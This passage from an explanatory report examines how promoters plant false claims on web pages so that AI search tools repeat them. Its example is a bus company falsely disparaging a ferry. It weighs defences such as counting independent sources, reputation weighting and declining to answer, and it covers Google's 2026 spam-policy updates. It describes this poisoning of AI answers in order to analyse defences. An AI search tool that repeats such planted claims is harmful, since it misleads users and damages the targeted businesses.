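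A vote among passages is easy to manipulate if one person can publish several of them. A search tool could instead count independent origins, treating pages that share a site, an author or copied text as one source. Liu and colleagues bought 13 posts from a vendor, spread over five websites. Those posts would get 13 votes if the tool counted pages and five if it counted sites, although they all had one origin.

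If a tool traced all the bus company's pages to the company, it would count them as one vote. The three honest pages might also count as only one vote, if they are all on the ferry operator's website. The resulting tie would at least show that the claim is disputed.

It is hard to tell whether pages on different websites have a common origin. Similar wording and publication dates are useful clues, but a promoter can vary both, and honest newspapers often print the same agency report. Counting websites is easier, but new domains are cheap, so it adds little to an attacker's costs.

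A tool can also give more weight to sites with an established reputation, as TrustRank does. Reputation takes time to earn, but attackers can sometimes buy it. When Google announced new spam policies in March 2024, it gave the example of someone who buys a domain that once belonged to a medical site and fills it with low-quality content (Google, 2024). Attackers can also post on a popular site with a good reputation.

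A reputation rule would hurt new and small sites most. As with TrustRank, the ferry operator might count for less than the bus company, even when describing its own boat. No published work seems to measure how much honest small sites would lose, or how well counting origins would work against someone trying to disguise them.

### Showing sources and declining to answer

Showing more about the sources would harm small sites less. An answer could include a warning such as "Only one website reports a failed inspection, and it belongs to a competing bus company." This is more useful than the bare links that most tools gave to Germain's hot-dog article. But the reader still has to notice the warning and decide what to believe.

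A tool could also decline to answer unless at least two independent sources agree. The bus company could not meet that requirement with pages published under its own name. However, the rule would also block a correct answer to "When does the ferry leave?" if only the ferry operator publishes the timetable, even though the operator is the best source. A more sensible rule would accept a company's own timetable but require independent support for its claims about competitors.

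Declining to answer also gives attackers another way to do harm. If they can't make a tool repeat a false claim, they may be able to plant enough conflicting pages to stop it from giving the true one. The bus company might benefit almost as much from an answer that nobody can confirm the ferry's safety as from the original lie.

### Google's rules in 2026

On May 15, 2026, Google changed its spam policies to mention AI answers explicitly. Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the update added no new rules, and Google said it made the change to clarify that the policies apply to all of Google Search.

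Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, also reports Google's position that it was already enforcing these rules. That may well be true, but the existing rules had not kept Germain's invented contest out of AI Overviews a few months earlier. The new wording makes it harder for marketers to claim they didn't know the rules covered AI answers.

Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get into AI answers. The penalties are the same as for ordinary search. Under the policies Google described in 2024, an offending site may rank lower or disappear from the results. If Google penalises a site by hand, it notifies the owner, who can ask for a review.

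*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) covers the June spam update. In October, Google extended its guidelines to a new category of spam in user-generated content. In *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, Montti (2026) interprets this as a sign of broader manual action. This could matter for AI answers because many AI search tools cite sites where anyone can post.

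No public figures seem to show whether any of these changes reduced the number of planted claims in AI answers. Southern cites a Cornell Tech paper as evidence that it is difficult to act against the pages where claims are planted. If someone planted a short comment on a popular Reddit page, as Zhang and colleagues simulated, Google could lower the page's rank, but that would also make the honest comments on it harder to find.

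The rules are better suited to large campaigns than to a single false page. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google's policy against producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or AI systems write them. A network of automated sites could break that rule, but the bus company has published only one travel page, with a useful timetable and a false paragraph. To treat that page as deceptive, Google would have to find out that the ferry had passed its inspection.
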